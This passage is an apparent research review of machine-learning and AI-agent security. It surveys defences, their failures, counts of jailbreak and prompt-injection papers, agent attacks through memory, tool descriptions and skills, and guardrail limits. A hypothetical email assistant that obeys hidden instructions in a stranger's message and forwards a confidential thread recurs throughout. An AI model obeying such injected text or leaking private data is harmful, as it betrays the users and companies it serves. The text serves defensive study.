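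Both approaches protect only a limited share of inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a smoothing method from 2020 certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the changes to all colour values, each between 0 and 1, add up to at most 0.5. When the limit is 3.0, it certifies 29.2%. Turning a single pixel from black to white is enough to reach 3.0, while changing every value by 8/255, as Bunzel's figures allow, adds up to about 96. The two limits permit different kinds of change, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the proof clearly covers only a small part of what an attacker might do.

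The Belfast team called certified defences impractical even for small models, because training took several orders of magnitude longer and accuracy on ordinary inputs was lower. That judgement is now partly out of date. Hu and colleagues' models have between one and two billion parameters, while most earlier models of the same kind had at most 32 million. Newer smoothing methods also reduce the computation needed for each certificate.

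To achieve **differential privacy**, the usual method calculates each record's effect on the parameters separately during training, caps its size, and adds random noise to the total. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one record, $M$ the training procedure and $O$ any set of possible results. The guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta,$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. This protects against membership inference and data reconstruction, because an attacker can't learn much about a record that hardly affected the model.

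Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, measured how much differential privacy reduced the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether short texts were positive or negative. Without differential privacy, the model was right 95.8% of the time. Accuracy fell by up to 2.0 percentage points at $\varepsilon=8$ and up to 7.6 at $\varepsilon=1$. The guarantee at $\varepsilon=8$ is weak in theory, since one record could make some result $e^8$ (nearly 3,000) times as likely, though real attacks may gain much less. At either setting, the guarantee covers only the texts used for fine-tuning, not the far larger body of text that the model's developer had used earlier.

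### Which attacks have defences

Reviewers classify defences in different ways, so the table below is approximate. It draws on the findings of the Belfast team, Abad and colleagues, Waheed and colleagues, and *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), as well as the reviews of poisoning, extraction and certified robustness discussed earlier. "Many" means at least 30 papers or a defence that reviewers call common, "some" means established methods without a clear count, and "few" means fewer than ten papers. "None" means reviewers know of no such defence, and a dash means they give no clear evidence. The table covers attacks older than language models.

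| Attack | Changing the training | Filtering data or inputs | Checking or repairing a finished model | Mathematical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Many | Many | – | Many |
| Poisoning without a backdoor | Some | Some | – | Some |
| Backdoor | Many | Few before training | Many | – |
| Model extraction | Some (watermarks) | Some (query limits) | Some (fingerprints) | None |
| Membership inference | – | – | – | Many (differential privacy) |
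| Data reconstruction | – | – | – | Some (differential privacy) |
| Property inference | – | – | – | None |

The clearest gap is in defences against property inference, in which an attacker learns facts about the training set as a whole. Differential privacy protects individual records, so it does not guarantee that such facts stay hidden. Duddu and colleagues mention methods that hide them in answers to database queries, but describe adapting these methods to machine learning as an open problem.

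The defences against extraction are mostly used after a model has been stolen. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and can later check whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. Fingerprinting also identifies copies but needs no special training, because the owner compares how the two models already behave. Both methods could help in a lawsuit, but neither prevents copying.

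The cells marked "many" also contain less variety than the word suggests. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences don't matter to someone testing the defence. A mapping study would count each variant as a separate defence paper.

### How one defence can help another attacker

Companies rarely face only one kind of attack, and a defence against one can make another easier. Duddu and colleagues surveyed seven defences and eight risks, which include discrimination as well as attacks. They trace most of the defences' side effects to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and to memorisation of particular records.

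Adversarial training makes membership inference easier. The model memorises altered versions of its training records, so its behaviour on those records differs more from its behaviour on new ones. Data reconstruction and property inference also become easier. Model extraction can also become easier, perhaps because a robust model gives the same answer to many similar inputs, which would let an attacker copy it with fewer queries.

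Removing outliers from the training data can fail to protect privacy. Outliers are most at risk because a model memorises them most, but when the owner deletes them and retrains the model, it memorises other records, which become more exposed than before.

Defences can also interfere with each other. Some fingerprints used to prove model theft are adversarial examples that fool both the original model and its copies. Adversarial training makes such examples harder to find, so protecting a model against evasion may make its theft harder to prove.

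Differential privacy usually makes evasion easier because it leaves the training examples closer to the boundary between classes, but one group found settings that made a model more robust. Its effect on backdoors depends on how many records the attacker controls. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model, using a training set of 67,349 texts, and measured how often the trigger worked.

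| Poisoned texts | Without differential privacy | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The protection disappears because 3,367 records that push in the same direction can have a large combined effect even when differential privacy limits the influence of each one. Testing only the first row would suggest that differential privacy stops backdoors, while testing only the last would suggest that it is useless.

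Many pairs of defence and risk remain untested. Duddu and colleagues list 14 of their 56 pairs as unexplored, and tested two of these themselves. Waheed and colleagues tested two more. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on how well attackers could infer a person's race or sex from a model, though one of their defended models was too weak for a firm conclusion. Removing outliers made a model less accurate but no harder to copy.

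### Defences that failed

Many published defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts this history for image classifiers. In early work, researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Another team then examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Attackers can often get round gradient masking by estimating the gradient or doing without it, and all seven defences failed.

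Carlini and colleagues report that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples later proved ineffective. The true number is probably higher. They explain that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so papers tend to break eight or more at once. A weak defence that no such paper covers stays in the literature unchallenged. However, researchers may choose to attack defences that look weak, so these results don't show what share of all defences would fail.

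The pattern extends beyond images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that researchers have found empirical privacy defences often look stronger than they are. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a team that tested eight published defences against indirect prompt injection and got past each one more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar failures for another twelve defences. It argues that testing language models is closer to ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target, and that people still often beat automated attacks. It therefore asks researchers to release defences simple enough for other people to probe.

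More researchers now test their own defences against attackers who know how the defence works, but many don't. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of backdoor defences account for such an attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These percentages don't measure the quality of the tests. Researchers tested over 73% of the defences on the small pictures of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

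Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on a selection of these defences. On ImageNet, only one defence stopped the backdoor and kept the model reasonably accurate. The others either failed to stop the backdoor or ruined the model's accuracy. A defence that passes the usual tests can therefore still be useless on realistic images.

Other people often can't check whether a published defence works. Carlini and colleagues collected published code for 211 distinct defences against adversarial examples, and could get only 46 of them running after a few hours' work on each. The rest usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Those 165 defences may still be sound, but a company would have to rebuild one before using it.

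Adversarial training and certified defences have lasted better than most other defences, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed image-and-text systems.

### From design to monitoring

The Belfast team divide the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and monitoring, and conclude that academic research mostly overlooks the last three, though they don't give a count of papers for each stage. Abad and colleagues use different stages, classifying defences by whether they act before, during or after training. For example, searching a finished model for backdoors happens after training, but it isn't monitoring if a company does it only once before release.

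The stage matters partly because different people control different stages. Adversarial training and differential privacy require control over training. A company that pays for access to someone else's model usually can't retrain or inspect it, so it can't use most of the defences in the literature. It can filter inputs, check outputs and limit who may use the system. Eykholt and colleagues say peer reviewers undervalue these measures.

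Researchers also leave out information that a company would need before deploying a defence. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences rarely report how long the defence takes to run, and that most don't discuss how it affects a clean model. The second omission is serious because most models probably have no backdoor, so a defence that slightly damages every clean model could do more total harm than the few backdoors it removes would have done.

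The Belfast team found no academic defences in use, but they searched public sources, which they acknowledge may not show what companies do. They also note that the first commercial products focus on monitoring inputs and outputs and blocking suspicious data. Monitoring may therefore be less neglected in industry than in academic journals.

Standards bodies and companies have written guidance for the stages that researchers overlook, but the Belfast team found that most standards also concentrate on design. The team gives only one example for each later stage. The development example is a document on assessing the robustness of neural networks, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner body for electrical standards. The deployment example is a standard from the same two bodies on managing AI within an organisation, and the monitoring example is a report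 by ETSI, a European standards body, on ways to mitigate attacks.

Two of the most relevant documents, ISO's guidance on security threats to AI systems and ETSI's on security testing, were still in preparation in early 2024, so the list probably understates what is available now. It was also somewhat inflated, since it included a NIST report on what people think about privacy in smart homes.

Academic papers include measurements but mostly concern design, and they tend to leave out development, deployment and security in production. Industry white papers cover these later stages, but most of their guidance is based on literature reviews, expert judgement and current events, with few measurements to support it. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues recommend testing the proposed frameworks in practice, for example by having a red team attack an organisation that follows one.

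Software tools could help companies apply the research, but most of the tools the Belfast team list are for finding weaknesses, not fixing them. The team conclude that most organisations lack the right tools, but a list of seven entries can't support that conclusion, especially as one tool, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, appears twice and does include defences. Using such tools still takes expert knowledge of AI, which many software developers don't have. Waheed and colleagues examined 11 software libraries and found none that let users check whether a defence against one attack had made a different kind of attack easier. They built AMULET to make this check possible.

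## What reviews of language model and agent security find

A company that builds on someone else's language model can't use most of the older defences and also faces newer attacks, especially if it runs an agent that can send email or execute code. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 have begun to count research on language models and agents.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Research on language models deals far more with jailbreaks than with prompt injection. The largest count is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers 932 arXiv papers published from 2023 to the first half of 2026, taken from a database kept by Promptfoo, a firm that makes tools for testing language models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the attacks that each paper mentions and sorted them into categories, leaving out attacks on training. When people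 checked samples of the output, Gemini had classified 92% of 200 attacks correctly and had found 76 of the 85 attacks in a set of papers.

Jailbreaks appear in 712 of the papers and prompt injection in 192, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is probably smaller. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as prompt injection only if it arrives through an outside source such as a web page, while NIST's taxonomy also includes injections that a user types directly. The database also covers agents poorly. When the team checked it against the references of a survey of agent security, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers that should have been there. They point out that the techniques in the other 18 still appear in their data because papers in the database cite them, but those 18 papers are missing from the counts.

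The share of distinct attacks that try to bypass a model's safety training fell from 92% in papers from the second half of 2023 to 74% in papers from the first half of 2026. The share that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16% over the same period.

Counts like these depend on first working out which attack each name refers to. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known jailbreak method under 29 names in 376 papers. *LLM in the Middle* notes that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, so a search for either term will return some papers about the other attack and miss some about the intended one.

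*LLM in the Middle* searched four databases for records that matched at least one of six terms for language models and at least one of 16 security terms. This broad search returned 2,217 records. Removing duplicates left 2,003, and screening titles and abstracts cut these to 436, of which 81 were themselves reviews of the subject. The final set of 198 papers included 156 from the search and 42 found by following references, so the search missed about a fifth of them.

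### Counting research on agents

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, reviewed 128 papers and documents from 2023 to October 2025. They found 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods, whereas the two agent surveys discussed earlier list more than three attack papers for every defence paper. Much of this difference is probably due to the search terms, because Kim and colleagues also searched for terms from traditional computer security, such as isolation and access control, which mostly lead to defences.

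Chu started with 1,634 records and kept 116 papers, then sorted each paper into one or more cells of a grid by the part of the agent it concerns and how long an attack takes to do harm. Chu required at least 20 citations for preprints from before 2025, but not for newer ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) is more lenient and includes a preprint with few citations if it introduces an important attack, system or benchmark.

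Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, counted attacks as well as papers. They gathered 186 sources up to July 2026, including security advisories and incident reports, and kept 98. In those they identified 284 distinct attacks. They counted attacks as distinct only if they worked differently or needed a different kind of access, so a new prompt or target model alone didn't qualify.

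| Class of attack | Sources | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 38 | 57 |
| Tools and tool connections | 21 | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval | 21 | 34 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 |
| Backdoors | 14 | 19 |
| Communication between agents | 12 | 18 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 |
| Goals and planning | 4 | 11 |

More sources describe prompt injection than any other type of attack, but the largest number of separate attacks are on tools. This is because sources on tools describe more than three separate attacks each on average, while sources on prompt injection describe one and a half.

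The total of 284 is approximate. Two people coded the sources independently and found 280 and 251 attacks, but only 164 were on both lists. They settled the differences afterwards. They had put 79% of the attacks they both found in the same class, so the classes are more reliable than the counts.

Some research with "agentic" in the title is closer to the older literature. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, reviewed 78 studies from 2015 to 2025. Their search required a phrase such as "adversarial attack" and a term such as "autonomous agent" or "reinforcement learning agent", but included no terms for language models or prompt injection. Their own experiments attack image classifiers. They also searched the Web of Science and found 101 records on adversarial attacks on agentic AI, against 973 on adversarial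 attacks on AI in general. They conclude that research on agents is at an early stage. That is plausible, but the count may miss relevant papers, because "agentic AI" is a recent phrase and many papers on prompt injection don't describe it as an adversarial attack.

Their screening figures also leave 48 records unaccounted for. Removing 312 duplicates from 660 records should leave 348, but they screened 300. Google Scholar and arXiv together supplied 48 records, so the review may have lost its preprints.

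| Review | Subject | Records found | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Attacks on language models in use | 932, from one database | 863 with relevant attacks |
| *LLM in the Middle* | Systems built on language models | 2,217 | 198 |
| Chu | Agents | 1,634 | 116 |
| Kim and colleagues | Agents | Not stated | 128 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Agents | 186 | 98 |
| Radanliev and colleagues | AI generally, including agents | 660 | 78 |

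### An email with hidden instructions

Suppose the company from the first section now runs its email assistant. A stranger sends an email with instructions for the assistant to forward a confidential thread. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email and forwards the thread.

This attack resembles evasion in its timing. The model is already trained, the attacker controls only an input, and the harm follows as soon as the model reads it. Most prompt injections work this way. In the corpus of Truong-Le and colleagues, 52 of the 57 injections take effect when the agent processes the attacker's text.

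The standard definition of evasion, finding the smallest change to an input that fools a classifier, still doesn't fit this attack. The stranger has no original message to alter, and the assistant may not give a wrong answer. It could summarise every email accurately, including the malicious one, and still forward the thread.

Chu attributes the problem to misplaced trust. An agent should give the most weight to its developer's instructions, then to those of the company running it, then to the user's, and the least to anything it reads while doing a task. Most agents don't mark text from a tool as less trustworthy, so a sentence in a stranger's email can carry as much weight as a request from the employee. Chu says this one flaw explains every attack on tool use in the corpus. It explains the email case well, but outside content can also do harm in other ways. Kim and colleagues describe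 a flaw in AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, that let a web page change what the user saw on screen without the model following any instruction.

How much damage the email does depends mainly on what the company lets the assistant do. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant follows the hidden instruction, $A$ the sequences of actions that its permissions allow, and $h(a)$ the harm from a sequence $a$. Then

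$$\text{expected harm} \le p \cdot \max_{a \in A} h(a).$$

Better training can reduce $p$, while tighter permissions reduce the second factor. The same model reading the same email can therefore do far more harm at a company that gives it looser permissions.

| What the assistant may do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Read one message and summarise it | A misleading summary |
| Search the whole mailbox but send nothing | A misleading summary that exposes other messages to the user |
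| Search the mailbox and send email | Private messages leave the company |
| Also delete mail or approve payments | Lost records or a fraudulent payment |

The risk of one permission also depends on the others. An assistant is fairly safe if it can search private mail but contact nobody, or if it can send email but see nothing confidential. With both permissions, it can leak the mailbox. Even the setup in the second row of the table is safe only if the surrounding software is well designed, because, as Kim and colleagues note, a program that automatically opens links in an agent's replies can leak data by itself.

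Accuracy on a test set measures none of this. Suppose the company tests the assistant on 10,000 ordinary emails and it sorts 99% of them correctly. None of the emails contains a hidden instruction, so the result gives no information about $p$. If the company added ten malicious emails and the assistant obeyed them all, accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, even with each counted as an error. A useful test has to give the assistant tools and some private data, then check whether the data leaked and whether the assistant completed the employee's task. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 test cases in simulated workplaces and other settings, takes roughly this approach.

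If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, timing also stops being a guide to the type of attack. The assistant might save the stranger's instruction as a fact about the company and act on it six weeks later. The attack then looks more like poisoning, although nobody has retrained the model. Chu points out that someone checking either day's log alone would see nothing wrong, because the first would contain an ordinary note and the second an ordinary lookup. Of the 144 entries in Chu's grid, 63 concern attacks that do harm at once, 42 concern attacks that do harm within the same session, and only 21 concern attacks that carry over from one session to another. The remaining 18 concern hidden triggers in a model or gradual changes in behaviour.

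Some of those gradual changes have no attacker behind them, which raises another problem of definition. An agent can drift from its purpose just by learning from unrepresentative experience. The Belfast study would exclude such cases as reliability failures, while Chu counts them as security threats.

### Memory, tools and the supply chain

Agents often look up documents and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers. Chu cites an experiment in which as few as five planted documents, in a collection of more than 10,000, produced the attacker's answer to chosen questions over 90% of the time. A retrieval system picks the few documents most relevant to the question, and those can be the planted ones. The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker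 needs here, although it is a reasonable first measure for a classifier.

Some of the newest research examines tool connections. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The model reads a description of what each tool does and when to use it. A malicious description can therefore mislead an agent even if the tool's code is harmless, and a company that reviews only code will miss it. A tool can also change after it passes inspection. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 68 of the 70 attacks in their tools class involve the way an agent finds, chooses or calls a tool.

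In Chu's review, extending the search by a year, to April 2026, raised the number of papers on immediate attacks through third-party components from four to eight. The review lists seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP.

The two reviews differ in how much of their material concerns the supply chain, meaning the outside components from which developers assemble an agent. Supply-chain attacks make up 18% of all attacks in the corpus of Truong-Le and colleagues, but third-party components account for only 8% of the entries in Chu's grid. The gap may be due to how the reviews searched for sources. Truong-Le and colleagues ran a dedicated search for supply-chain attacks, which supplied 50 of their 186 candidate sources. Many of these sources concern skills, which are packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a particular task. Definitions don't explain the gap, because Chu's 8% includes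 malicious MCP tools, most of which Truong-Le and colleagues count separately.

Poisoned models and datasets are also part of the supply chain, but agent reviews mostly count them under other categories or leave them out. Truong-Le and colleagues classify a model with a hidden trigger as a backdoor. Iyer and colleagues found 414 types of attack on training in the papers they reviewed and excluded them all. The supply-chain rows therefore give a good picture of research on tools and skills but underrepresent research on models.

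The usual defence is to check where a component came from. A digital signature shows who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed tool can still have a malicious description. Chu proposes a bill of materials for agents, which would list every model, prompt, memory store and tool with its version and permissions to make a compromised component easier to trace. This is still only a proposal, and for a closed model the list would have to rely on a certificate from the provider.

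### How reviews judge guardrails

A guardrail is a filter outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that most tests of guardrails measure only how many jailbreaks get through, and should also measure false alarms and the overhead guardrails add.

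They also distinguish the share of jailbreak attempts that a guardrail lets through from the share that produce a harmful answer, which also depends on how often the model refuses. If a guardrail lets through half of all attempts and the model behind it refuses 90% of those, the overall success rate is 5%. If the model refuses only 20% of them, the rate is 40%. A paper that reports only the 5% figure could make a weak guardrail look excellent.

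Wang and colleagues measure how much delay and graphics processor memory a guardrail adds. They also measure its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks. This rate matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If the company receives 10,000 emails a day and five contain hidden instructions, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails will raise about 100 false alarms and at most five correct ones, and staff might soon learn to ignore it.

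Guardrails also tend to work only against the attacks their designers anticipated. One early type flags text that a language model predicts poorly, which catches jailbreaks containing strings of gibberish but misses those in ordinary prose. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites research in which guardrails' performance varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and simple filters sometimes matched or beat advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks. It also cites a test in which some evasion methods got past widely used guardrails up to 100% of the time.

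Email is even harder for a filter that looks for harmful content. "Forward this thread to our accountant" is an ordinary request if an employee makes it and an attack if a stranger hides it in a message. Kim and colleagues think that many false alarms occur because the distinction between safe and unsafe instructions is unclear, and that better detection can fix only part of the problem. Checking where text came from avoids some of the difficulty. For example, a company can limit an agent to approved websites, but it can hardly do the same with email, since a useful inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

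### Limiting what an agent may do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to design the system so that little harm results. Kim and colleagues review several ways to do this.

- **Privilege separation** splits the agent in two. One part plans the work from the employee's request and never sees the emails. The other reads the emails but can't call any tools. A hidden instruction reaches only the second part, which can write a bad summary but can't forward anything. This design causes trouble when the task depends on an email's content, as when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's message requests.
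- **Information flow control** attaches a label to each piece of data and follows it through the system. A rule might say that text from a stranger can't influence which tools the agent calls, or that confidential text can't go to an outside address. The labels tend to spread. Once the assistant has read one untrusted email, a cautious system may treat everything it writes afterwards as untrusted, until it can do almost nothing. Tracking the labels also slows the agent down.
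- **Human approval** makes the agent ask before it does something risky. Coding agents commonly use it. If the requests come too often, people start to approve them without reading, and many users don't know enough about security to judge them anyway.

According to Kim and colleagues, most tests of privilege separation use generic prompt injections in simplified settings, so it is unclear how well the defense would work with real file systems, databases and websites.

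They also examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web. None tracked the flow of information, and only two separated privileges. All three coding agents asked for human approval of risky actions, but none of the web agents did, even though they read far more text from strangers. These agents change quickly, so the details may be out of date. The team studied AutoGPT separately. Its developers had fixed known weaknesses by restricting what a hijacked agent could do or display, but they had not fixed the injection that let an attacker hijack it. The restrictions limited the damage from harmful actions the developers had thought of, but left the agent exposed to any others.

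There is fairly little research on such limits. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 452 safeguards, of which 247 try to prevent an attack, 141 try to detect one, and 48 try to contain the damage. Only 14 repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory, and 2 help an organisation recover afterwards.

Few of the safeguards have strong evidence behind them. The team found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack, but researchers had tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them. The team judged the protection strong in 32 of the tested cases, partial in 107 and limited in 139. Some of the weak results come from papers that introduce a new attack and test it against one or two simple defences. Those researchers want to show that their attack works and have little reason to choose the best defence, so the figures may understate what a well-chosen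 safeguard can do.

Most of these reviews recommend using several defences together. Chu offers a proof that this is necessary. Suppose a defence examines only one kind of data, $R_i$, and an attack changes only another kind, $R_j$, with no overlap between them. Then

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}] = \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{no attack}],$$

so the defence is useless against that attack. The result is correct, but nearly all the work is done by the assumption that the two kinds of data don't overlap. In the email case they do. The stranger's text arrives through a tool and then becomes part of the model's input, where an input filter could catch it. The practical case for layers is simpler: every defence so far fails some of the time, and different defences tend to fail on different attacks.

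### Gaps that several reviews name

| Gap | Named by |
|---|---|
| Tests cover too few attacks or use unrealistic settings | Iyer and colleagues, Chu, Kim and colleagues, Truong-Le and colleagues |
| Researchers use inconsistent names | Iyer and colleagues, Truong-Le and colleagues, *LLM in the Middle*, Radanliev and colleagues |
| Little work covers attacks that take effect later | Chu, Truong-Le and colleagues |
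| Guardrails have costs and false alarms that tests should weigh | Wang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues |
| Few safeguards help with recovery | Truong-Le and colleagues |
| Agents' timing and network traffic might leak secrets | Kim and colleagues |
| Agents' logs are too poor to show who caused a harmful action | Chu |
| No benchmark covers attacks that disrupt a service | Iyer and colleagues |

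The agreement in the upper rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviews aren't fully independent. Truong-Le and colleagues cite Chu's review and the one by Kim and colleagues, which Iyer and colleagues also cite. The agent reviews draw on many of the same papers.

The complaint about tests has the best support, since two teams checked the benchmarks directly. Iyer and colleagues drew a grid of 24 cells, combining four things an attacker might want with six ways of getting them. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, covers four cells. Two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both cover the same two others. Three more jailbreak benchmarks cover no additional cells, so 18 have no public test. The grid has its own flaws. One of the cells covered by the agent benchmarks is stealing information through indirect prompt injection. The email case fits that cell exactly, yet the team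 classified no attacks there. Their rules must have put such attacks elsewhere. Chu, using a different grid, found no benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions.

Chu's other findings about gaps are less well supported. Attacks that act slowly on groups of agents, third-party components or governance take up 6 of the grid's 28 cells but only 6.3% of its entries. Chu says these are the most severe threats, but the review doesn't measure severity. It also reports that seven cells have no defence, but this is based on only 15 or 18 defence papers (Chu gives both numbers). If each of 15 papers covered a single cell, at least 13 cells would be empty, so a corpus this small is bound to leave some cells empty.

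A gap that only one review names could still be real, because the review teams looked for different things. Truong-Le and colleagues noticed the shortage of recovery measures because they sorted safeguards by what they do after an attack as well as before it. That shortage matters for the email assistant because deleting the stranger's message wouldn't remove a false note from the assistant's memory.

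Two of the reviews disagree about attacks that disrupt services. Iyer and colleagues think such attacks could be very serious, and cite one that made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal, at the owner's expense. Chu considers them rare because agents are seldom the main target of people trying to disrupt a service. Neither review has data on how often companies experience these attacks.

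## How research assumptions compare with the way companies run AI

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) examined how many companies are open to the attacks that papers describe, which counting papers can't show. They asked 271 people who work on AI systems whether an outsider can reach the training data or the model's parameters, inputs or outputs. They then compared the answers with the access an attacker needs for poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and property inference.

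The answers date from April to July 2023. Grosse and colleagues found respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups for machine learning practitioners, and asked each to describe a single project, "for example your favorite". About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and 28% at companies with more than 1,000. The team didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey covers companies that build or adapt models.

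### What outsiders can reach

Most of the complete answers fit one of two patterns. In 32.8% of all cases, outsiders can submit inputs and see the outputs but reach nothing else, and in 25.1% they can't reach anything. In another 7.4%, outsiders can submit inputs but can't see the outputs. For example, a spammer can often send a company as much mail as they like without learning which messages got through.

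For the research side of the comparison, Grosse and colleagues relied on existing reviews, including those by Cinà and colleagues on poisoning and by Oliynyk and colleagues on extraction.

| Attack | What the papers assume | What respondents report |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The attacker knows the parameters and can submit inputs | Possible for 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | The attacker can submit inputs; 8 of 11 papers need 100 to 1,000 queries | Possible for 34.6%; 4.8% set a limit in that range |
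| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other 3 alter more | Outsiders can reach the training data in 6.6% of cases; at most 10.7% take 10–30% of it from public sources |
| Backdoor planted through data | 20 of 32 papers alter 10–30% of the training data, and the other 12 alter less | Outsiders can reach both the training data and later inputs in 4.7% of cases |
| Backdoor in a model from outside | In 12 of 32 papers, the victim fine-tunes someone else's model | 48.1% fine-tune third-party models |
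| Model extraction | 5 of 40 papers need fewer than 100 queries | Possible for 35.3%; most allow no queries, very few or an unlimited number |
| Membership inference | The attacker can submit inputs and see outputs | Possible for 37.3% |
| Property inference | The attacker knows the parameters | Possible for 4.8% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are relevant in practice, but that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. Here "relevant", like "possible" in the table, means only that some respondents run a system that gives an attacker the necessary access. Nobody tested the attacks on these systems, and many would fail even with that access.

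The smaller percentages are based on very few people. White-box evasion was possible for 11 of the 271 respondents, so even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of around 6 points for the whole survey, but that also assumes random sampling. The respondents were not a random sample, because they chose to answer an unpaid questionnaire about AI that they received through LinkedIn. Three-quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in North America or Europe.

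The percentages are too low because people who skipped a question still count in the total. Only 201 people answered every question, and a quarter of respondents left at least one of the four main questions on access blank. Excluding that quarter, the share open to black-box evasion could be as high as 46%, and the share open to white-box evasion about 5%.

The percentages also leave out some plausible attackers. The questionnaire offered three answers about access: open to third parties, under access control, and not accessible. Grosse and colleagues count employees and clients as having controlled access, so their main figures exclude disgruntled employees and fraudsters who open customer accounts. The figures also depend on respondents knowing how outsiders could get in. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher.

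### Poisoning public data

The 6.6% figure for training data covers only the final dataset that a company trains on. An attacker could alter the data earlier, for example by editing a web page that the company later copies. Only 30.3% of respondents said they took no training data from public sources, and another 20.7% didn't answer. The remaining 49%, including many who kept the finished dataset closed to outsiders, took at least some or didn't know how much.

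The claim that few companies match the 10–30% assumption is less secure. As printed, the questionnaire offered 10–15% and 25–50% as answers for how much of a respondent's training data was public, but nothing between 15% and 25%. Anyone in that gap had to choose a wrong answer or skip the question, so Grosse and colleagues had to estimate how many respondents fall between 10% and 30%.

The comparison also treats two different quantities as if they were the same. The share of data that comes from public sources is only a ceiling on what an attacker there could alter. Let $q$ be the public share of the training data and $c$ the share of that public data that the attacker controls. If the attacker has no other way in, the poisoned fraction is

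$$\alpha = qc.$$

A company that takes 60% of its data from public sources falls outside the survey's 10–30% range, but an attacker could still poison 10% of its data by controlling a sixth of the public part. About 29% of respondents took at least 10% of their data from public sources or didn't know how much they took. The attacks in these papers could therefore, in principle, reach up to 29% of the systems, not just the 10.7% in the 10–30% range.

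Even so, the papers assume more control over the data than an attacker is likely to have. Controlling a sixth of everything a company collects from the web would be very hard, and poisoning 30% of the data in this example would require controlling half. Attacks that need very little poisoned data therefore matter most here. Waheed and colleagues, for instance, planted a reliable backdoor in an undefended model by poisoning only about 0.1% of the texts. With $q = 0.6$, an attacker could poison that fraction by controlling one in 600 of the public texts. Grosse and colleagues list a handful of papers that alter less than 3% of the data and call for more such work.

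They also point out that nobody knows what checks companies run on public data. A company that removes duplicates or uses only well-known sources might unintentionally stop a crude attack. More experienced companies and respondents with more AI experience tended to take a smaller share of their data from public sources, but both correlations were weak.

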